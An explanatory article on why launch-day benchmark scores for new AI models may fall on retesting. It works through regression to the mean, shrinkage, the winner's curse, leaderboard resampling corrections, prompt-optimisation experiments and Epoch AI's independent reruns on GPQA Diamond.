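# Regression to the mean in launch-day benchmark results for new AI models

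## Why might a launch-day score be expected to fall?

A launch-day score is a benchmark result published when an AI model is released, usually by the company that built it. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. The items might be multiple-choice questions in graduate physics or faults in real software that the model has to repair. The score is usually the percentage of items that the model gets right. Customers, journalists and officials often have little other evidence about the model in the first days after its release.

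Other people later test the model. Some do an independent rerun, testing the released model on the same benchmark without the developer. Others write new items or use a held-out set, which contains items that the benchmark's makers keep from the public and from developers. The second score is sometimes lower than the first. One possible reason is regression to the mean, the tendency of a result chosen for being extreme to be less extreme when measured again, because part of it was luck.

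### How a launch-day table comes about

The developer makes several choices before reporting a launch-day score. It saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, during training and releases only one of them. It sets the reasoning effort, which controls how much computation the model uses before it answers. It also chooses the harness, the software a model needs to take a test, which sets the model's prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts. Finally, it chooses the tests and which runs to report.

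OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, discloses some of these choices. Its results tables have about forty rows, and each score is "the maximum at any effort". OpenAI ran the tests in a research environment or through its programming interface, where output may differ slightly from that of the public ChatGPT. For ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning in unfamiliar environments, it used its own harness with two settings changed. For the coding test FrontierCode, it added an instruction to write clean code and avoid needless test files. For OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it reported partial credit on a subset of tasks that work without internet access. OpenAI gives reasons for several of these decisions and says it did not optimise the FrontierCode instruction for the test, but a different tester might have made any of them differently.

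Developers select the tests as well. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded by hand the 231 benchmarks they found in the release announcements of 139 models that 11 developers put out in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of just one model. The most popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular in 16%. The developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results.

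Some of this scatter has innocent explanations. The 139 releases include models for images, audio and video, which need different tests from a chatbot, and developers drop old benchmarks once every model does well on them. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, the more technical documents in which a developer may report results missing from the announcement. Most importantly, they could count only the tests that developers showed, not any that developers ran and left out. The study therefore shows that the tests in a launch-day table are a selection, and that the selection differs between developers, but not that the missing scores were worse. OpenAI's Astra tables include rows where a competitor is ahead, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

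### How much of a score is luck

Selection matters here because the scores are noisy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its makers could have asked. What a reader wants to know is how the model would do on the whole pool. The score on one draw will miss that figure by some amount, and this variation, from the draw of items and from randomness in the model's answers, is sampling noise. Its typical size is the standard error. For items that are simply right or wrong, the formula is

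standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of items. Take a model that scores 85% on 198 items, the length of GPQA Diamond, a popular set of graduate science questions. Then p(1 − p) is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Dividing by 198 gives 0.00064, and the square root of that is about 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The usual 95% range is 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 80% to 90%. Because n sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items. AIME 2025 has only 30, and a model that scored 90% on a single pass through it would have a standard error of 5.5 points. (Developers often average many passes over so short a test, which helps with part of the problem.)

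It helps with only part because the noise has two sources. Miller splits the score on an item into the model's average result on that item over many tries, x, and a random remainder, ε, for the particular try. The variance of the overall score, which is the square of its standard error, splits the same way:

variance of the score = ( variance of x + average variance of ε ) / n

Running the model more times on the same items reduces the variance from randomness in its answers, but not the variance from the choice of items. In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. The variance of that chance (x) is 1/12 and the average variance from randomness in the answers (ε) is 1/6, so the randomness accounts for two-thirds of the total. That share would be far smaller for a model that gets each item either nearly always right or nearly always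 wrong, and most of the luck would then come from which items the benchmark contained.

An independent rerun of a launch-day benchmark collects new answers to the same questions. If those questions happened to suit the model at launch, they still do, so the rerun can reproduce the score almost exactly even though the score overestimates what the model can do in general.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. When they come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, the real standard error can be much larger. Miller calculated that it was more than three times as large for DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark.

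### Regression to the mean

The term "regression to the mean" comes from the study of heredity. In 1886 the English scientist Francis Galton, in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their parents, 205 couples. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with the men's, then averaged each couple's heights. The general average was 68¼ inches. Children of tall couples were also taller than this, but on average by only two-thirds as much as their parents. For couples averaging 70½ inches, which is 2¼ inches above the general average, Galton's rule gave an expected height of 69¾ inches for their children, or 1½ inches above it. The 68 children of such couples in his table had a median height of 69½ inches. Children of short couples were also short, but less so than their parents.

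Galton explained this by ancestry. He argued that a child also inherits from remote ancestors, who are of average height taken together, and that this dilutes the parents' contribution. But when he started from unusually tall men and looked up their parents, he found that the parents departed from the average by only one-third as much as the sons. (The fraction is smaller because the average of two people varies less than the height of one.) Ancestry cannot explain this, since the sons could not have influenced their parents' heights. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, attributes the effect to statistics rather than genetics. If people in either generation are selected for extreme height, their relatives in the other will tend to be less extreme.

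Leroy and Frongillo (2026) give a cleaner example, one without inheritance, in *Time to Stop Focusing on Catch-Up Growth*. They imagine two trained people measuring the same 200 children within minutes of each other, each making small errors. The 20 children who came out shortest in the first set of measurements will have a higher average height in the second, although no child has grown and the average for all 200 stays the same. Some of the 20 were in the group because the first person measured them as shorter than they were, and the second person has no reason to repeat those errors.

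Regression to the mean requires both noise in the measurement and selection on the noisy result. A second measurement would equal the first if there were no noise. With noise but no selection, the second score would be as likely to be higher as lower, so there would be no reason to expect a fall.

A launch-day score can be expected to fall even when the developer reports it honestly. Suppose a developer has two checkpoints that would both score 85% on the whole pool of possible questions. On the benchmark, one gets 87% and the other 83%. The developer sensibly releases the first and reports its 87%, but the best forecast for a fresh set of questions is still 85%. The rejected checkpoint would probably have improved on a second test, but nobody outside will ever run it. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a critical article from July 2024, Chan similarly allows that developers may exaggerate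 unintentionally, because it is hard to know how well a model performs.

The "mean" in that example is the model's own long-run score, so the argument gives no reason to expect a new model to fall to the level of older ones. A large real improvement will still show up in a second test. An evaluator who has only the first score can try to anticipate the fall by shrinkage, moving the score towards a prior expectation, and further the noisier it is.

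Selection can also happen outside the company. Even if a developer runs one checkpoint once and reports the result, readers will pay most attention to the top-ranked model, which is more likely than the others to have been lucky. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) study this form of the problem, known as the winner's curse, which is the expected overstatement in the score of whichever candidate comes out on top of a noisy comparison. They point out that each model's score is an unbiased estimate on its own, and that sorting the scores introduces the bias. Keeping the test items secret does not remove it, since a model can be lucky on a private test as easily as on a public one.

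### Five reasons for a lower second score

A later score might be lower than the launch-day score for five reasons. The first is that someone selected a result that was high partly by luck, and this is the only one of the five that is regression to the mean in the strict sense.

A second reason is that developers can choose which settings to report. The best result at any reasoning effort shows something the model can really do, and a tester who uses the same effort should get about the same score, but one who uses the default may not. Chan gives an early example from OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in 2024. The model scored 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, and 87.2% under the method used for the other models in the comparison. MMLU has about 16,000 items by Chan's count, which makes the standard error only around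 a quarter of a point, so the 1.5-point gap is probably due to the prompt rather than luck. Outside testers can also get higher scores than the developer, because they are sometimes better at elicitation, the work of finding prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a model can do.

The third reason is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A milder, related problem is tuning to the test, where a developer trains the model for the kinds of items a benchmark contains. Both raise the benchmark score by more than they raise the ability it is supposed to measure. This gain is not due to chance in one run, so it will appear again whenever anyone tests the model on the same items.

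Fourth, the second test may be harder. People often write a new version of a benchmark because models have come close to full marks on the old one, so they have good reason to make the new items more difficult. A fall then reflects the difficulty of the new items and is very little evidence about the first score.

The fifth reason is that the public may not get the system that the developer tested. Companies update models without changing their names and put safety filters in front of them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when outsiders tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the filters refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

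The five reasons predict different things, which gives some hope of telling them apart.

| Reason for the fall | If the test had many more items | On a rerun of the same items | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected luck | The fall shrinks towards zero | Only the luck in the answers disappears | Models at the top fall, while models at the bottom tend to rise |
| Selected settings | No change | No fall if the tester copies the settings | The gap closes when the settings match |
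| Contamination or tuning | No change | No fall | A fall on new items of equal difficulty, and mainly in models that could have trained on the old ones |
| A harder second test | No change | Does not arise | Nearly all models fall, including those too old to have seen either test |
| A different released model | No change | A fall even with matching settings | The developer's original version still gets the first score |

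In practice the reasons overlap. A developer who takes the highest score across several effort levels is choosing a setting, but if two levels are equally good, the higher score is also the luckier one. Similarly, a developer who chooses among many checkpoints by their scores on one public benchmark will tend to pick one that happens to suit those particular items. Its score will stay about the same on a rerun and fall on new items, as it would if the developer had trained it on the test. A longer test helps distinguish this kind of luck from contamination, because it reduces only the luck.

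New items can differ from old ones in difficulty as well as novelty. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and 39% on a version that OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months. The gap could arise because the model had already been exposed to the old flaws or because the new ones are harder.

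The remedy in medicine is a control group. Senn simulated the blood pressure of 1,000 untreated people on two occasions. The average for the whole group barely changed, but the average for the 285 people with high first readings fell by more than 2 millimetres of mercury, which a doctor could have mistaken for the effect of a treatment. Benchmark testers could similarly retest models that drew little attention at launch along with those that made headlines. If luck is the explanation, the headline models' average score should fall while the other models' average stays about the same.

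## How much should a top score fall by chance alone?

Of the reasons a second score might be lower, selected luck is the only one an outsider can estimate before the second test. The estimate depends on how noisy the benchmark is, how many candidates competed, and how much they differed in actual ability.

### Shrinking a single score

The usual model of a noisy measurement is

observed score = true score + noise

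The true score is what the AI model would get on the whole pool of possible items. The noise averages zero, with standard error σ. Suppose that, before seeing the result, a forecaster expects the true scores of models of this kind to average m, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of τ. Suppose also that the noise and the true scores both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution.

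The best forecast of the true score is then a straight line in the observed score. The line passes through m, since a model that scores exactly what the forecaster expected gives no reason to adjust. Its slope, B, is the covariance of the true and observed scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. The noise is unrelated to the true score, so the covariance is just the variance of the true scores, τ². The observed scores vary for both reasons, so their variance is τ² + σ². This gives the shrinkage formula:

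expected true score = m + B × (observed score − m), where B = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

B is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from real differences between models. When the noise is small relative to these differences, B is close to 1 and the forecast is close to the observed score, but when the noise is much larger, B is close to 0 and the forecast is close to m.

If m = 60 and τ = 10, and a new model scores 85% on a 30-item benchmark, its forecast score on fresh items is about 76%. Calculating this requires σ, which depends on the unknown true score. Using the observed 85% instead would understate the noise if the high score was lucky, so we use trial and error to find a true score that matches the forecast it produces. At a true score of 76%, σ is 7.8 points, B is 100/(100 + 60.8), or 0.622, and the forecast is 60 + 0.622 × 25, or about 76%. (Working out σ from the observed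 85% would give 77.5%.) If the benchmark has 500 items, σ is only 1.6 points, B is 0.97 and the forecast is about 84%. The same launch-day score should therefore fall by about nine points on fresh items if the benchmark has 30 items, but by less than one point if it has 500.

This formula does not include the number of other models tested. If m and τ describe the candidates correctly, the shrunk score is right on average even for the winner, because the highest scores are reduced the most. However, the correct values of m and τ are hard to know.

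One solution is to estimate them from the whole group of scores. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, did this for 18 baseball players. They used the players' batting averages (the share of official turns at bat that produced a hit) after 45 turns each in the 1970 season to try to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. All eight players who started above the group's average of .265 did worse afterwards, and nine of the ten who started below it did better. The group's average stayed at .265.

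From the spread of the 18 early averages, Efron and Morris estimated that noise caused 79% of the variation, so they kept 21% of each player's distance from the group average. They did this on a transformed scale that gave every player about the same amount of noise. This cut the total squared error of the predictions from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players. The method rests on work by the statistician Charles Stein, which *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (Scientific American, 1977) describes. Stein showed that, for three or more averages, a suitable kind of shrinkage gives a lower expected total error than using the averages unchanged.

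One of the three failures was Roberto Clemente, who began the season at .400. Shrinkage predicted .290 for him and he hit .346. Efron and Morris had deliberately included him because he was already known from other years to be exceptional. When they limited how far any one prediction could move, his became .334 or .351, depending on the limit. A new AI model may be in Clemente's position if its developer's earlier models already led the field. In that case, a forecaster who shrinks its score towards the average of all models will probably lower it too much. The right m is the score the forecaster would have expected from this particular model.

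### The best of several equal candidates

It is also possible to ask how high the best score would be if the candidates did not differ at all. With k equally good candidates and independent noise, the winner's score exceeds its true score by c × σ on average. The multiplier c is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution:

c = ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

In this formula, φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x)^(k−1) is the chance that all the other k − 1 draws fall below x. The integral has no simple general solution, but a computer can evaluate it, and it gives about 1.54 for 10 candidates and 2.25 for 50. If each candidate has a true score of 75%, σ is 7.9 points on 30 items and 1.9 points on 500.

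| Equally good candidates | Average overstatement of the winner | On 30 items | On 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 4.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 6.7 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 12.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 17.8 points | 4.4 points |

A developer who tries ten such checkpoints on a 30-item test can expect the best to score about 87%, and with 50 checkpoints about 93%. On 500 items the figures are 78% and 79%. Adding candidates has a surprisingly modest effect: going from 10 to 50 raises the overstatement by less than half, while going from 30 items to 500 cuts it by three-quarters. (Similar arithmetic applies when a company tries out many versions of a model on Arena, the public site that rates models by users' votes between two anonymous answers.)

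Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, traces the term to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. In their simplest case, a decision-maker has three options that are all worth zero, estimates each with a standard error of 1, and picks the one with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect to be disappointed by that amount. Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian adjustment to correct for this, and the shrinkage formula is a simple case of it.

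The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the option that scores highest is then often the best one. The 2006 paper underestimated the disappointment that remains, and Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced its figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* after a reader found an error in the simulation. With true values one standard error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 first reported, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. It drops to 0.21 when the gaps are two standard errors and to 0.07 when they are three.

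For a larger field of candidates, the shrinkage formula and the expected maximum combine into one expression. The winner's observed score is on average c × √(τ² + σ²) above the middle of the field, and a fraction 1 − B of that lead is noise. So

average overstatement of the winner = c × σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive an equivalent formula. For ten candidates with true scores around 75% on a 500-item benchmark, the overstatement is 3.0 points if they are equally good, 2.1 points if their true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and 0.6 points if the standard deviation is 10. Luck therefore matters most when the top candidates have similar true scores, which is also when people pay most attention to small differences.

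Selection can occur even with a single candidate. Hu and Tang consider a developer who makes a system worse by exactly one standard error but keeps the change only if the system scores higher with it. The change will pass by luck about one time in six, and when it does, its measured effect will be too favourable by 1.53 standard errors on average. A company that tests one new version and releases it only if it beats the old one is in a similar position, although its new versions are presumably better on average than the change in this example.

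### Why shared items reduce the effect

The calculations so far assume that each candidate's luck is independent. But models on the same benchmark answer the same items, so they share part of their luck. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy items, every candidate's score goes up. This shared luck does not help one candidate beat another, so choosing the winner does not select for it.

Let ρ be the correlation between two candidates' errors. The shared part of the noise then has variance ρσ² and the part peculiar to each candidate has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Only the second part affects the ranking, so for equally good candidates the average overstatement becomes

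c × σ × √(1 − ρ)

If ρ is 0.75, the effect is half as large. With ten equal candidates and 500 items, the winner's score would then be 1.5 points too high instead of 3.0. Two checkpoints from the same training run probably give the same result on most items, so their correlation may be above 0.75. Models from competing companies are likely to differ more.

Hu and Tang measured something close to this in experiments where an AI model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions. Between 44% and 60% of the noise variance in each rewrite's measured gain over the current instructions was specific to that rewrite, and the rest was shared with the other rewrites from the same round.

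The published score still includes the luck that models share, and another kind of selection can bias that luck upward. A developer that prefers to report benchmarks on which its model did well will tend to choose some whose items happened to be easy for current models in general. Comparing the winner with its rivals on the same benchmark would not reveal this, because their scores would be too high as well.

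### What resampling finds on public leaderboards

Xu and colleagues' *SOTA or Luck?*, published in November 2026, estimates the winner's curse on real leaderboards without assuming that the models are equally good or that their errors are independent. Xu and colleagues start from a table of every model's result on every item and imitate the process that produced the leaderboard:

1. Draw a random sample of items from the benchmark, allowing repeats. The sample is smaller than the benchmark: N^0.9 items from a benchmark of N, or 268 from 500. Each item brings all the models' results with it, which preserves the correlation between them.
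2. Rank the models on this sample.
3. Take the model that came first and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample. The difference is an instance of the luck that helps a model to win.
4. Repeat the process 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by the square root of the sample size divided by N, because a small sample is noisier than the full benchmark.

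The result is the amount to subtract from the leader's score. The same procedure gives a correction for every other rank. Low-ranked models can receive an upward correction, since bad luck helped put them there.

The first step uses small samples so that chance gaps between models have less effect on their ranking. Suppose two equally good models happened to score 79.2% and 78.8%. With samples of the full 500 items, the first model would come out ahead too often. In a smaller sample, the noise is larger relative to the 0.4-point gap, so the models' order changes more often, as it would on a new benchmark. But if the samples are too small, the noise hides real differences too.

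Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks from five families, which cover software engineering, customer service, instruction following and the general quality of answers. The correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. They also recorded how often each entry took each rank in the samples. They then grouped entries into tiers whose members the benchmark could not clearly put in order. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks had more than one entry in the leading tier. Seven of the results were:

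| Benchmark | Items | Entries | Top score | Correction (points) | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78% | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00% | 3.07 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67% | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20% | 0.90 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83% | 0.54 | 3 |
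| Tau2-Bench Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25% | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81% | 0.09 | 2 |

The two shortest tests have the largest corrections. WildBench's correction is tiny, probably because the test has nearly a thousand items and a judge model grades each answer on a scale, which produces less variation than pass-or-fail grading. On the Telecom test, the leader's score is so close to full marks that luck can't have raised it much.

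Xu and colleagues analysed SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, in the most detail. The February 2026 version they used has 173 entries, each a model combined with a harness, and two entries tied for first place at 79.2%. The correction lowers both to 78.3%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-placed entry came first in 26.4%, so the benchmark hardly separates the three. The leading tier has 13 entries under the default rule, which uses the middle 80% of each entry's ranks, and 29 entries with 99% of the ranks.

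The simple formula, which assumes independent candidates, would have predicted a correction of 3.0 points, more than three times the estimate of 0.90. A 79.2% score on 500 items has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the expected maximum of 13 independent draws is about 1.67 standard errors above the mean. The estimate is smaller because entries that attempt the same faults tend to succeed and fail together, and because the 13 are unlikely to be exactly equal. The formula will therefore tend to predict too large a fall on a public leaderboard.

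Even a correction of 0.90 points is larger than the typical rise in a top score. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks out of 500. Seven of the 13 rises were smaller than the correction. Xu and colleagues conclude that a developer who claims a record should lead by more than the estimated overstatement.

This does not mean that seven of the records were just luck. The correction applies to the leaders of early 2026, and earlier leaders faced fewer rivals. Each previous record was also the top score in a noisy comparison, so some of the overstatement cancels out when a new record is compared with the old one. Several small steps may add up to a real advance even if no single step is convincing. But one new record with a margin of half a point is little reason to believe that the new entry is better than the old one.

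Xu and colleagues then tested their corrections by splitting each benchmark at random into two halves. They ranked the entries on one half and looked up the leader's score on the other, repeating this 200 times per benchmark. The leader's average score was lower on the second half in all 14 benchmarks, by a mean of 2.38 points. Subtracting the correction from the leader's first-half score reduced the mean error to 0.73 points. For SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18.

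The 2.38-point fall isolates regression to the mean about as well as benchmark data can, because both halves use the same entry, harness and set of recorded answers, and neither half is more contaminated or more difficult on average. Halving the number of items multiplies the bias by about 1.4, so the leaders' scores on the full benchmarks would be too high by about 1.7 points on average.

The corrections were less accurate on very short tests. On LiveBench instruction following, where each half had 25 items, the leader fell by 7.83 points and the correction accounted for only 4.61. On Tau2-Bench Airline, which also had 25 items in each half, the correction was 5.94 points, but the leader fell by only 4.35.

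Xu and colleagues also ran a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, in which they knew every entry's true score. On average, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high before the correction and 0.21 points too high after it. The typical error for any one simulated leaderboard fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55. The correction removes most of the bias common to winners, but it can't be used to determine whether a particular winner was lucky.

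The same simulation shows that shrinkage can correct too little. Xu and colleagues tried a version that, like Efron and Morris's, estimates the average and spread from all the entries. It removed only 22% of the winner's overstatement, compared with 85% for their own method. This is probably because the full list includes weak and strong entries, so the spread is wide and B is close to 1. But many entries at the top are close together, so their order can easily be due to luck. The earlier example has the same problem, since with m = 60 and τ = 10, an 85% score on 500 items shrinks by less than a point. That would be too little if the model had just beaten nine others of about the same quality.

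When entries are closely matched, the top score's overstatement shrinks in proportion to the standard error as the test gets longer, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. SWE-bench Verified would need roughly 2,000 tasks to reduce the overstatement from 0.90 points to 0.45. This assumes that the new tasks are of the same kind as the existing ones and that the entries stay the same.

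The method has several limits, most of which Xu and colleagues state. It treats items as independent draws from one larger pool, although SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 bugs from only 12 software projects. Allowing for this made little difference, since the correction for first place alone was between 1.12 and 1.20 points under three ways of sampling. The lower figure of 0.90 comes from averaging over the two tied places. The method uses each model's first answers, so it leaves out variation between repeated runs. It also does not cover contamination, repeated submissions that respond to earlier scores, or selective reporting.

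The correction can also subtract too much from a clear winner's score. In a simulated contest on 500 items between models with true scores of 50% and 60%, the winner's score was less than 0.01 points too high, but the correction subtracted 0.18 points. When the true scores were 50.0% and 50.5%, the worse model won 43.4% of the time, and the winning score was 1.23 points too high on average. The correction reduced this error to 0.22 points.

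For launch-day scores, the method is also limited because it can use only the entries on the public leaderboard. If a developer tried 20 checkpoints and submitted one, the correction doesn't account for the luck involved in choosing among them.

### Experiments that record the selection

Some recent experiments on software that automatically improves a prompt or harness record the rejected candidates as well as the chosen one. The software tries many versions on one set of items and keeps the highest-scoring one, which the researchers then score on a held-out set. These systems search much harder for a high score than a developer who compares a few checkpoints, and they often use very small sets of items, so the size of the drop in score between the two sets does not carry over directly to launch-day scores.

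Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, asked five AI models to improve another model's harness on four kinds of task, including research in a fixed collection of documents and command-line work. The models could see their overall score on 36 to 98 validation items, depending on the task, but never saw the test items. In 115 (71%) of the 162 runs with both validation and test scores, the final harness's test score was lower than the best validation score seen during the run.

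Ursekar and colleagues claim only that the best visible score is optimistic. They caution that their data cannot separate the effect of selection from a mismatch between the validation and test items. If the two sets were equally hard and selection had no effect, the score should have fallen in about 81 of the 162 runs. More fell than that, and the excess would be very unlikely if the runs were independent. But all the runs on a task used the same validation and test items, so one test set that happened to be hard could account for a large part of the excess.

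Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of luck in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*. They used two optimisers, SkillOpt and GEPA, to improve the instructions given to two open models. On competition mathematics with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, SkillOpt tried 20 revisions on 50 selection items and raised the score by 6.0 points, from 78% to 84%. On 250 held-out items, the score rose by 0.4 points.

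To estimate how much gain chance alone could produce, Giummarra and colleagues took the differences between the old and new instructions on each item, removed the average difference and flipped the signs at random. They did this 20 times, once for each revision, kept the best result and repeated the procedure 20,000 times. The median gain was 6.2 points, although no simulated revision was better than the original. The expected-maximum calculation gives a similar 6.3 points, since the standard error of a gain was 3.4 points and the expected maximum of 20 draws is 1.87 standard errors. A gain of 6.0 points was therefore about what the best of 20 such revisions would have shown by chance.

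GEPA also gained 6.0 points with the same model on the same kind of problem, and most of its gain was real. It had compared only three candidates on the full set of 100 validation items. In the simulation, luck alone produced a median gain of 1.9 points, and a gain of 4.9 points or more in one case out of 20. On the held-out items, GEPA gained 4.4 points on the same measure, which combined accuracy, format and reliability, and its share of correct answers rose from 85.2% to 90.8%. (SkillOpt's measure counted only correct answers.) The number of items and candidates was enough to tell that GEPA's gain deserved much more trust than SkillOpt's gain of the same size.

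In another of their runs, the fall was too large for this explanation. Using Qwen3.8-27B as the model, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on 100 selection items from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. On the held-out items, its new instructions scored 3.2 points lower than the original prompt. But the original prompt scored 62% on the selection items and 82% on the held-out items, a gap that luck in the choice of items can hardly explain. Something about the items or the test setup must have differed between the two stages, so this reversal is weak evidence about regression to the mean.

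Hu and Tang designed their experiments to measure the effect of test length. In each round, a small Qwen model saw some of its failures and wrote four new versions of its own instructions. The program scored them on a selection set, which had the same items in every round, and kept the best version if it beat the current one. A separate set of 600 items gave a good estimate of the real accuracy. Hu and Tang fixed the design and hypotheses of their main study before running it, and repeated each of the study's four combinations of model and task eight times.

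With 16 selection items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the held-out items. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points higher. On Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' questions by topic, the reported scores of the programs with 16 items rose by an average of 12.5 points, while their real accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

The formula for the winner's curse worked well on average when Hu and Tang applied it to changes accepted in the first round, before the selection items had been used for any other choice. They took its prior from a separate pilot experiment and accounted for the program keeping only apparent improvements. With 16 items, the formula gave an overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed value was 9.1. With 64 items, the formula gave 3.8 and the observed value was 3.2. With 256 items, the figures were 1.3 and 0.1. For individual combinations of model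 and task, the formula was sometimes wrong by several points. It doesn't apply to later rounds, because a version that won by luck keeps its lucky score on those items and each new version has to beat that score.

The overstatement also occurred when the starting instructions were good. Hu and Tang gave the newer model Qwen3.5-4B instructions that already worked well and let it continue with 16 selection items. In the four planned runs, the reported gain on TREC, a test of classifying questions, averaged 12.5 points, while real accuracy fell by 2.2 points. When they ran GEPA with 16 validation items, the reported gain on TREC was 38.8 points and the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, the reported gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. With 256 items and the same budget of 1,000 evaluations, the reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points.

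The best candidate can win even when its score is inflated. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a change, including one that chose the best version on half of the items and required it to win again on the other half. None beat simply keeping the highest scorer over whole runs. Picking the top candidate can be sensible, but it is a mistake to treat its winning score as a forecast.

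As a remedy, Hu and Tang tried scoring the first and last versions on 64 items that had played no part in the selection. For the runs with 16 selection items, this removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is ordinary sampling noise from a short test, and it is still as large as many of the gains people want to measure. They estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred fresh items.

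## Do independent reruns of the same test give lower scores?

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks, tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, a popular set of 198 graduate science questions, and got nearly the same scores as the developers had published. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. This is the best evidence against a general fall in scores after launch day, although the comparison could only have detected quite large differences.

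### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI chose each developer's best performer among the models released between 2023 and 2025 that it had tested itself. It copied the developer's score from the release paper, blog post or documentation. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. In its own runs, Epoch asks every model to reason step by step and leaves the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, at the default. It runs most models 16 times on this test and averages the results.

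For each model, Epoch calculated a z-score by dividing the difference between the two scores by the standard error of Epoch's own score. A z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 would have counted as significant.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
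| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% (third party) | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

The published scores are 0.7 points higher on average. But Mistral's figure doesn't really belong in a comparison of developers' own scores. Without it, the average difference is 1.1 points, and six of the seven published scores are higher than the rerun scores.

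Epoch's test had almost no chance of finding a difference that small. The average standard error in the table is about 2.7 points, so a difference has to exceed about 5 points to be significant. If a developer's score were 1.1 points too high, the test would detect this about 7% of the time, barely more often than the 5% of the time it would flag an accurate score by mistake. Eight results without a significant difference are good evidence against large exaggerations on GPQA Diamond, but very little evidence against small ones.

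These standard errors are also the wrong ones to use for comparing the developer's score with Epoch's. Most of the noise they describe comes from the choice of questions, which was the same for both, so it cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference comes from randomness in the models' answers and any differences in how the developer and Epoch ran the test.

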